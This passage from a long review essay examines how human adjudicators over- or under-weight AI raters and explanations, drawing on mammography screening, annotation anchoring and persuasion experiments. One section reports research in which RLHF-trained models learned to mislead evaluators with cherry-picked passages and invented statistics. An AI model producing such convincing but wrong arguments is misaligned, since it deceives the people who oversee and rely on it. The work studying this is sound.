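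Cancers per 1,000 women flagged is a fairer measure of how useful the flags were, because a stricter panel doesn't raise it. By this measure, flags raised only by the AI were still about twice as productive as flags raised only by one radiologist (10 against 5), though the numbers of cancers are small and both figures are minimums. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, say that panels may have recalled fewer of the women flagged only by the AI because the signs in their images were less obvious. They planned to count interval cancers among the women the panels cleared, which would show whether the panels had rejected correct flags.

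The lower rows of the table are better evidence that panels gave the AI too little weight. Panels recalled 14% of mammograms flagged by one radiologist alone, 57% of those flagged by two radiologists, and only 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Yet the number of cancers found per 1,000 was 5 in the first group, 14 in the second and 97 in the third.

Missed cancers can't plausibly account for that gap. For the mammograms that two radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, the panels would have to have missed about 52 cancers among the 269 women they cleared for the rate to reach 97 per 1,000. About one in five of the cleared women would then have had cancer, compared with only one in 40 of the women the panels recalled, whose mammograms looked more suspicious.

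Panels most clearly rejected a correct AI when they recalled women it had cleared. They recalled 623 women whom radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and further tests found cancer in 18. The AI was right about the other 605. Following it would have spared those women the worry but missed the 18 cancers, and it is up to the screening programme to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to find one cancer. Panels demanded much stronger grounds before acting on the AI's flags than on radiologists' flags. The cancers they found through those AI flags included a 6 mm invasive tumour in a woman whose score of 54 barely passed the AI's threshold of 53.4.

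German panels were more willing to act on the AI alone. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added a different commercial AI to the double reading of 15,356 women. Subtracting the double-reading figures from the totals leaves 861 women flagged only by the AI. The panels recalled 149 of them (17%) and found 10 cancers, or about 12 per 1,000 women flagged. Their recall rate was nearly four times the Swedish rate, but they found about the same number of cancers per woman flagged. This is weak evidence that the Swedish panels were not dismissing large numbers of visible cancers, since the software and population were different and the German panels found only 10 cancers.

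### Too little weight, counted twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own, which the breast-screening data on panel decisions do not show. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. Judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them, but their average accuracy did not improve.

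To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the readings:

log(odds reported) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's answer) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives such an answer when the condition is present than when it is absent. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to the radiologist, the correct weights would be 1 for both the AI (b) and the radiologist's own reading (d). In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

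Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI then gives an answer nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If she gave full weight to both her initial estimate and the AI's answer, her estimate would rise to 69%. With the measured weights, it rises to 34%. A colleague who started at 45% would move to 60% with the same weights. If both act only above 50%, she rejects the AI's answer and her colleague follows it, whether or not the AI is right.

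This largely reconciles the present evidence with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong answers. Readers who give the AI the same modest weight can adopt its mistakes when they are in doubt, yet keep their own answer when they are confident and the AI is right. Readers in those experiments mostly changed their minds about doubtful findings, whereas a consensus panel probably starts out fairly confident about a mammogram that two radiologists have already cleared.

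The radiologists made a second mistake, which partly hid the first. They treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that answer is a reason to raise the estimate for that patient. But if the radiologist has already seen strong signs of disease, for which the AI would normally give 70%, the 30% is a reason to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's answer should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from the one it suggested on its own. On average, seeing the AI's answer made those readings worse.

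Readings also got worse when the AI's estimate was in the uncertain middle range, and better when it strongly indicated that nothing was there. These effects roughly cancelled out. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these habits, most cases are best left either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its answer. Results varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did improve with the AI's help.

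### Why panels might resist where single readers gave way

In the Stockholm trial, panels reviewing a mammogram that only the AI had flagged knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that this nudged panels towards clearing the woman, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. A test would show the colleagues' opinions to some panels and hide them from others, using the same mammograms. The closest experiment, by Sossavi and colleagues, provides evidence about suspicion of the source but little about the influence of an opposing human opinion. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave the AI too little weight even when they saw no colleague's opinion, so an opposing human opinion can't be the whole explanation.

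The London readers also saw only boxes from the AI. Warren and colleagues propose showing each box's confidence value and type of finding. Like Xi and Golden, they also call for better explanations of AI output. Nobody has yet compared panels with and without such explanations. Confidence values alone don't seem to be enough, because the Stockholm panels had scores and Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had probabilities, yet both gave the AI less weight than its record justified.

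False alarms may also lead adjudicators to reject correct flags. The 93 women whose cancers the London pairs dismissed had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Warren and colleagues think the stray boxes may have distracted the readers or made them distrust the correct ones. But the AI may also misplace more boxes on images that are difficult for everyone, in which case the difficulty could explain both the stray boxes and the dismissals. In the German study, none of the flags for calcium deposits alone with a score under 75 marked a cancer. Dropping such flags would be easy to test and might make panels take the remaining ones more seriously, but no one has shown that it does.

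The best-supported explanation is that cancer is rare. Of the 8,732 London arbitrations, 8,148 concerned healthy women, so a pair of arbitrators that cleared everyone would have been right 93% of the time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a set with a high share of cancers, and their results are some evidence that readers adjust to how common cancer is. But the readers' lack of earlier images may explain part of that adjustment, and it occurred in first readings rather than arbitrations. No study has varied how common cancer is among cases where an AI and a person disagree.

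If rarity is the main cause, other adjudicators may show much less of this resistance. In Stockholm, only about 1% of the cases flagged by the AI alone led to a confirmed cancer, so a panel there would find the AI wrong in nearly every such case. A fact-checking adjudicator whose AI and human raters are equally accurate would find the AI right in about half of their disagreements, so she would have no reason from experience to lean against it.

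## How does seeing the AI's label change the accuracy the AI is credited with?

Adjudicators raise an AI's measured accuracy when they lean towards its answers and lower it when they lean against them. The size of the error depends on how often they lean and how many items they judge. In experiments where people corrected or reviewed a machine's labels, the error was often large.

### A thousand items

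Suppose an AI rater and a human rater answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 85% of them and the human on 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 680 | 170 |
| AI wrong | 120 | 30 |

The raters agree on 710 items, of which both get 680 right and 30 wrong. (With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must match.) The organisation accepts these 710 answers without review. The other 290 items go to an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time.

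If the adjudicator decides blind, she sides with the AI on 153 of the 170 items where it alone is right and, by mistake, on 12 of the 120 where it alone is wrong. She therefore decides 165 disputes for the AI and 125 for the human. Adding the 710 agreed items gives the AI a score of 87.5% and the human 83.5%.

Now suppose she can see the AI's answer. She adopts it without examining the dispute 30% of the time and judges the rest as before. She sides with the AI in all 87 disputes she doesn't examine and, on average, in 115.5 of the 203 she does, or 202.5 in total. The AI's score rises to 91.25% and the human's falls to 79.75%. The share of reference labels that are correct falls from 94.1% to 91.4%, because the AI is right in only 59% of the disputes and she would have been right in 90%.

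The AI's true lead over the human is 5 points. A blind adjudicator would estimate it at 4 points, and the adjudicator who sometimes defers would estimate it at 11.5. An organisation using the second estimate to decide whether to replace its human raters would see more than twice the real difference.

The general formula for the AI's gain over its blind score is

inflation = f × D × (1 − w)

where f is the share of disputes in which the adjudicator adopts the AI's answer unexamined, D is the share of all items that are in dispute, and w is the blind AI win rate, meaning the share of disputes that the AI would win if she couldn't see its answers. Here that is 0.3 × 0.29 × (1 − 0.569), or 3.75 points. The factor 1 − w is there because adopting the AI's answer makes no difference where she would have chosen it anyway. She adopts 87 answers, but only 37.5 of them give the AI a win that it would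 not otherwise have had.

| Disputes in which she adopts the AI's answer | AI's score | Human's score | Correct reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 88.75% | 82.25% | 93.2% |
| 30% | 91.25% | 79.75% | 91.4% |
| 60% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 88.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 71.0% | 85.0% |

In the last row, the AI scores 100% because it wins every dispute, and it would do so however bad it was.

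A weaker AI gains more from the same deference. If the AI were right on only 70% of the items, 380 would be in dispute, and blind adjudicators would side with it on 150 of them, for a score of 77%. If adjudicators who saw its label adopted its answer on 30% of the other 230, its score would rise by 6.9 points, compared with 3.75 for the better AI. An organisation comparing the two would see the better AI's lead shrink from 10.5 points to about 7, when the true difference is 15.

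The formula assumes that the adjudicator defers on a random set of disputes. Radiologists deferred mostly on doubtful findings, and an adjudicator may do the same. If she defers only where her own decision would have been a toss-up, w is 0.5 for those items and the inflation is 4.35 points. The assumption doesn't matter much in this example, but it would matter more for an AI that wins nearly all or nearly none of its disputes.

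Adjudicators can also favor the human's answer, as the screening panels in Stockholm seem to have done. If our adjudicator adopts the human's answer without examining it in 30% of disputes, the AI's score falls by f × D × w, or 4.95 points. The AI then scores 82.55% and the human scores 88.45%, so the human appears clearly more accurate even though the AI is the better rater.

### The errors nobody reviews

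Even the blind scores are too high. The AI is right on 85% of the items and scores 87.5%, and the human is right on 80% and scores 83.5%. The main cause is the 30 items that both raters got wrong, which count as correct for both because nobody reviews them. With a perfect adjudicator, the scores would still be too high, at 88% and 83%, because she would never see those items.

The remaining difference comes from the adjudicator's own mistakes. The adjudicator sides with the human in 17 cases where the AI was right and with the AI in 12 where the human was right, which makes the two raters' accuracies look closer than they are.

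Medical testing has the same problem. The FDA, the US regulator of medical products, warns in its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests against discrepant resolution, in which researchers retest only the patients on whom a new test and an older one disagree. In the guidance's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients. A definitive test on the other nine matches the new test's result for eight, so the new test appears to be right on 219 patients (99.5%). But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed about, so the new test was right on only 212 (96.4%). It missed seven of the 51 patients with the condition, whereas the revised results suggest that it missed one of 46.

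The FDA also notes that this kind of review can only raise agreement, even if a coin toss settles each dispute. In the worked example, the AI agrees with the human on 71% of items, and coin tosses would raise its score to 85.5%. The FDA's guidance says that unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy require a reference standard (the best available method of finding the truth) and a check of at least some of the cases where the tests agreed. The FDA also rejects any comparison that uses the new test's own result, as happens when an adjudicator adopts the AI's answer.

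Thirty shared errors is probably an underestimate, because raters tend to make errors on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, the AI and the human in the example would share 60 errors instead of 30. Only 230 items would reach the adjudicator, and her blind decisions would credit the AI with 90.5% accuracy, 5.5 points too high.

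The figure might not apply to a model and a person, because language models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. But the error rates that Shi and colleagues reported for Sonnet and for people who hadn't seen its output imply a correlation of nearly 0.4. Those were difficult judgements about AI safety, and the correlation may well be lower on simpler tasks.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the scoring of current models. The researchers set out to correct an existing collection of 4,917 words in context, each labelled with a dictionary sense. They sent an item to review only if at least six of eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disputed its label, which selected 363 items. Three lexicographers reviewed these without knowing which sense came from the old label or from a model, although the screen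 highlighted senses that either had favoured. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The 4,554 items not sent to review kept their old labels.

If GPT-5.5's answer and the old label are wrong in the same way, the label stays wrong and the answer is counted as correct. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that every correction moved a label towards a reading that at least one frontier model preferred, which they call a "structural tailwind" for such models. GPT-5.5's family does not score highest on the contested items, which is some evidence against a large bias towards that family. But it doesn't rule out a bias towards language models in general, since other models may share GPT-5.5's mistakes.

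Blinding the reviewer doesn't remove the bias that comes from reviewing only disagreements. *TalkTag* (Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech. Where the model's output differed from the reference, a reviewer judged both versions without knowing which was which. This protects well against deference, but because the reviewer saw only disagreements, the review could turn the model's apparent failures into successes but not its apparent successes into failures.

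An organisation can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the agreed items, though it needs an accurate reviewer. In the worked example, about four in every 100 agreed answers are wrong. An adjudicator who errs 10% of the time would overturn about 13 in every 100, including nine or ten that were right, so the organisation would need to correct the result for her errors.

### Correcting a parser's drafts

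Linguists faced this problem long before language models became raters. To score parsers, which are programs that identify the grammatical structure of sentences, researchers need sentences with the correct structure marked. For decades, they often had a program draft these annotations and a person correct them. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether this practice inflates the program's measured accuracy.

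Their annotators were five MIT students with two months' training and about five months' experience. They labeled 360 sentences (6,979 tokens, or roughly words) from essays by learners of English, giving each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two.

Students were randomly assigned to four tasks for each sentence. One annotated it from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third corrected a draft by the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected a draft by the RBG parser. The three students who checked drafts did not know whether a person or a program had produced them. They also had to mark their approval of each word, which made it harder to accept a draft without checking it. This produced three reference sets for the same sentences.

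The table gives each parser's labelled attachment score against each set. The score is the share of words for which the parser gets both the dependency and the relation right.

| Parser | Human-based set | Corrected Turbo drafts | Corrected RBG drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.29% | 89.16% | 84.42% |
| RBG | 82.05% | 84.86% | 87.87% |

The two parsers score almost the same against the human-based set. When the reference set is made by correcting one parser's drafts, that parser scores three or four points higher than the other. Averaged over the two parsers, errors appear to fall by 35.6% when the reference set comes from the parser's own drafts.

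Each parser also scores higher against the other's corrected drafts than against the human-based set. The two parsers often make the same choices where a person would choose differently, and the reviewers let many of those choices stand. A reference set that people built by correcting one AI's output can therefore raise another AI's score.

These results fit the formula. The reviewers saw every word, so D is 1, and w is the parser's score against the human-based set. The apparent fall in errors therefore equals f. On balance, the reviewers accepted about 36% of the parser's choices that the human-based set counted as errors. Some reviewers presumably considered a debatable choice and judged it acceptable, so the share they adopted unexamined was probably lower.

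For each sentence, the fifth student judged the places where the sets differed, again without knowing where each version came from. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The corrected drafts were therefore somewhat worse overall, but the judges still preferred them in about four cases out of ten, so part of the parsers' higher score was deserved.

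The worst labels were those that only one parser had chosen and a reviewer had approved. For these, the judges preferred the human-based version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had chosen the same label, that figure fell to 52% for parts of speech and relations and 58% for dependencies.

The quality comparison was not quite fair, because two people worked on each human-based annotation and only one on each corrected draft. In 1993, the Penn Treebank project found that corrected drafts of part-of-speech labels were better than labels made from scratch. Berzak and colleagues may have found the opposite because they added the second person. The extra review can't easily explain why each parser did best against its own drafts, though, because each draft had one corrector, whichever parser produced it.

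### Crowdworkers and GPT-4

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a similar test with language models on a much more subjective task. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccination. For each quotation, workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people annotated each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

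One group worked unaided. Three others saw the themes GPT-4 had suggested. One of these saw them as a line of text, another as a line of text that named AI as the source, and the third as highlights already on the answer form.

The unaided majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, while the majorities that had seen the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

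Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers, although the assisted form had one extra question. They felt more confident in their answers. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as unaided workers, so the suggestions don't seem to have made them stop reading.

The same calculation as for the parsers gives a much higher f. The unaided majorities rejected 60% of GPT-4's suggestions, and the assisted majorities accepted about 70% to 80% of those rejected suggestions. One likely reason is that the task is subjective, so a reasonable person could often accept or reject a theme.

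Majority voting probably added to the effect. Suppose a suggestion raises each worker's chance of choosing a theme from 40% to 70%. The chance that at least three out of five choose it then rises from 32% to 84%. Voting cancels out mistakes people make separately, but these five had all seen the same suggestion.

Professional assessors were less easily swayed. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, on whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. The assessors agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they could see its answer. That corresponds to an f of about 0.37, close to the parser result. However, the two figures come from different topics, and some of the increase may be because the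 second set was easier to agree on.

On some tasks, a suggestion hardly matters. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the labels annotators gave to objects in photographs with and without a proposed class. It reports a clear pull towards the proposed class in some datasets and a weak one or none in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. The pull depended on how ambiguous the picture was and how distinctive the class was.

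Fatigue may also matter. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who verify a model's labels start to approve them passively as they tire. It suggests measuring this effect by comparing verified labels with fully manual ones.

None of these people were settling a dispute between two raters, so adjudicators may defer less often. If they deferred at the rates in the parser, assessor and crowdworker studies, the credited accuracy of the AI in the worked example would rise by 4 to 10 points.

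### Are the assisted labels simply better?

People may have accepted the suggestions because they were right. If so, the errors were in the unaided labels, and 0.79 is a fairer score for GPT-4 than 0.47.

This is plausible for some tasks. Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed and had another person judge them from scratch. Where the first assessor had worked unaided, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Where the first assessor had seen GPT-4o's answer and rejected it, the figures were 52% and 37%. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One extra judge does not settle the question, but this is the right kind of evidence because the new judge did not start from the AI's label.

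Deferring to the AI makes the labels more accurate when the AI is right in more of the disputed cases than the person who defers. In the worked example, the AI is right in 59% of disputed cases and the adjudicator in 90%, so deferring makes the labels less accurate. A tired crowdworker applying a subjective list of themes may be right far less often than 90% of the time.

But more accurate reference labels can give a less accurate estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the adjudicator in the example knows nothing and settles the 290 disputes by coin toss. On average, 82.5% of the reference labels are then correct, and the AI scores 85.5%, close to its true accuracy of 85%. If she always adopts the AI's answer instead, 85% of the labels are correct, but the AI scores 100%.

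Researchers can tell whether AI help improved the labels only by using a reference that the AI did not influence, and the choice of reference can change the answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), annotators assessed 50 medical images with and without AI. AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% against the dataset's original labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% against an independent radiologist standard that covered only the 27 unambiguous images. The smaller gain might mean that the original labels overstated the AI's benefit, or only that clear images left less room for improvement. Balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer diagnosis equal weight, rose 4.6 points on those 27 images, so some of the benefit was probably real.

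Researchers often point to agreement between annotators instead, since it needs no reference. Agreement tends to rise when everyone sees the same suggestion. Berzak and colleagues recount that in the Penn Treebank project, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's draft. In the crowdworker experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

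Agreement between adjudicators is a poor measure of how good their labels are, because it rises in the same way whether the AI's suggestion helps everyone find the right answer or leads everyone to the same wrong one. Two adjudicators who each get 90% of the disputes in the worked example right, with independent errors, agree 82% of the time. If both adopt the AI's answer on the same 30% of disputes, perhaps the ones that look hardest, they agree about 87% of the time, but each is now right in only 81% of disputes. If each instead adopts it on a separate random 30%, their agreement falls to 73%, and each is still right in 81%.

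*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of rising agreement. Eighteen people divided videos into segments, and most worked faster when they could edit a model's draft, with a median time saving of 35%. Their segments also became more alike, which the paper attributes to clearer boundaries between segments and not to a change in what the labels mean. That may be right for video, where a good draft can show people a cut they would otherwise have placed slightly early or late. But the segments would also have become more alike if people had left the model's boundaries unchanged.

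More reviewers won't necessarily help. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that if reviewers share a persistent bias, such as a preference for the longer of two answers, a method that treats their judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Asking another person whether the existing label is right may then add no information, but under some conditions asking for a new label does. This is a good reason to have people label from scratch.

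Using a second AI may not solve the problem either. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, better than either matched the unaided workers' labels. The models may have identified the themes more accurately than the workers did, or they may have made the same mistakes.

On a task like this, the right answer itself may be unclear. For the theme "Health Education & Support", the F1 between GPT-4 and the unaided workers was only 0.20, and Schroeder and colleagues think GPT-4 may have interpreted the theme differently. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the F1 was 0.76. If the workers adopted GPT-4's interpretation, their labels measured something slightly different, which can change the findings as well as the model's score. Unaided workers found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, making this motive the rarest of the personal motives.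 With GPT-4's suggestions, workers found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

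## Does a fluent rationale win whether or not it is correct?

A rationale almost always comes with an answer, so when an adjudicator reads both and sides with the AI, either or both may have influenced her. Some of the experiments with language models can't separate the two effects. Jain and colleagues added the reasoning and the verdicts at the same time, and Shi and colleagues showed each candidate answer together with its rationale.

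Experiments that separate the AI's answer from its rationale suggest that the answer accounts for most of the influence on readers. Adding a rationale makes readers more likely to accept the answer, and can do so even when the answer is wrong. The exceptions seem to occur mostly when readers can check the rationale against material in front of them.

### The answer first, then the reasons

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text written by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced another model's output. Students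 earned money for each correct answer and were told on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Before seeing the AI | After its answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It also didn't help them tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. When the AI was wrong, students were right in 33 of 98 cases both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, they were right in 70 of 108 cases before and 67 after. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

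A rise of 0.2 points in confidence is small, but it could matter if an organisation reviews only the verdicts its adjudicators are unsure about. If rationales make adjudicators more confident without making them more accurate, the organisation will review fewer of their wrong verdicts.

### Changing sides

In that experiment, the explanations hardly changed anyone's answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found many more changed answers on a different task. Their 283 online participants used a table of grades, credits and family background to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, they made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had most influenced it, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or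 several paragraphs of text.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Participants with no experience of AI who read the text explanations switched almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Those who read the same explanations but had used AI before switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

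These percentages are uncertain. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and split the results by experience only descriptively. Only some of the 74 people who saw the texts were novices. The AI was wrong on about four of the 15 cases, so a couple of unusual cases could have shifted the 73.3% considerably. Comparing the texts with the bare suggestions is also risky, because the groups that saw them took part in different rounds with different AI systems.

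One of the texts suggests how a wrong answer can come with a good argument. ChatGPT wrote the texts from a list of numerical weights, one of which showed that an unemployment rate of 8.9 had counted slightly in a student's favour. ChatGPT explained this by saying that a stable economy may have helped the student find part-time work, although the data contain nothing about a job. If the rate had counted against the student, ChatGPT could have written an equally plausible story about hardship.

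It isn't clear how closely people read these stories. In nearly 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Most of those tested also missed an instruction hidden in an explanation, though the AI had agreed with them in that case, so they had little reason to read on. An explanation may not need fluent prose to persuade people. Among participants with AI experience, the bar charts were the most misleading format, and they switched 59.0% of the time when the AI was wrong and 53.0% when it was right.

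### Claims and headlines

The idea that explanations help until they are convincingly wrong comes largely from an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In it, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims from a game in which players write statements to fool each other. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and another also saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which gave the right verdict on 78% of claims. Overall accuracy was 59% without the explanations and 74% with them, but the explanations lowered accuracy when they were wrong.

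| | Claims the AI got right | Claims the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and AI explanation | 87% | 35% |

The explanations persuaded people more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so people were not simply copying it, but they still persuaded people far too often when it was wrong. Where the AI was right, the explanations removed 26 of the 39 points of error (two-thirds), and where it was wrong, they removed 14 of the 49 points of accuracy (29%). However, every explanation included a verdict and no group saw the verdict alone, so the 14-point loss might have come entirely from the verdict.

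*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of an AI's wrong label alone with that of a wrong label plus a misleading explanation. 589 people rated how true news headlines were, from 1 to 5, and could revise each rating after seeing the AI's response. Some people saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an earlier model. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A misleading explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little under half the effect of the label alone.

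Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although this comparison was not in their registered plan. The misleading explanations need not have been better arguments, because an honest explanation of a true headline mostly confirms what the reader already thinks and so can change the rating only a little, whereas a misleading one argues against that belief. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so these were presumably better than GPT-3's usual output, though perhaps no better than a current model's first attempt.

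Misleading explanations persuaded readers less when the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. That is encouraging only if wrong answers usually come with bad logic, and training can make that less common.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that get high predicted ratings. If raters reward answers that look right, the language model may learn to produce answers that look right even when they are wrong.

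Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer and argument about a story, and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

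After training, the models' answers were hardly any more correct, but people approved of them more often. On stories, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

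A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on what the training shows. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had never seen the stories at all. The language model could therefore only learn to sound right. When they gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluation.

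Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about how readers judge answers, because the flaws in the training don't affect what the evaluators did. With the same questions and time limit, the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model had learned to argue better.

### Why reasons persuade

People may take a reason as a sign that whoever gives it knows the subject. Danry and colleagues describe 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, in which people complied more often with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Si and colleagues' participants often wrote that they trusted an explanation because it quoted a source, or because they knew nothing about the topic themselves. Trust in AI can't be the only cause, because in Danry and colleagues' experiment a bare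 label more easily misled people who trusted AI more, but adding an explanation had about the same extra effect on them as on everyone else.

Checking also takes longer than reading. Si and colleagues' participants took about one minute per claim with the AI's explanation and two and a half with passages from Wikipedia. Suppose an AI's argument has five steps, with exactly one false step when its answer is wrong and none when it is right. An adjudicator with time to check two steps will miss the false one 60% of the time. If the AI is wrong in half of the disputes she sees, then after finding no fault in two steps she should still think there is a 37.5% chance that it is wrong. She may well be much more confident in its answer than that.

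Checking every step of an argument would still not reveal what it leaves out, such as the range of vitamin C figures missing from the AI's reasons about strawberries. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model picked out story passages that supported a wrong answer, and this misled even evaluators who went back to the story. The model also made up evidence. In one case it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as grounds for agreeing.

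Readers are better at noticing when an argument contradicts itself. When Si and colleagues' participants correctly overruled a wrong explanation, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted its own verdict. One explanation said it was false that a man died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried. This protects readers only when the model contradicts itself, which training can make less common. Wen and colleagues' untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but their trained model did this less often.

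Assertive wording is also a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it here. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or long. Confidence can also make an argument less persuasive. One participant in Si and colleagues' study rejected an argument because it seemed to be trying too hard.

### An argument against a bare label

In most of these experiments, one person weighed an AI's argument against their own opinion. An adjudicator weighs it against the opinion of a human rater, who has often recorded only a label. In that case, the adjudicator sees the AI's argument but none of the rater's reasons, which may have been excellent.

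*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a one-sided argument can sway people. Participants rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that people in many households share a bedroom. The table gives the average ratings for 50 questions about social situations.

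| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
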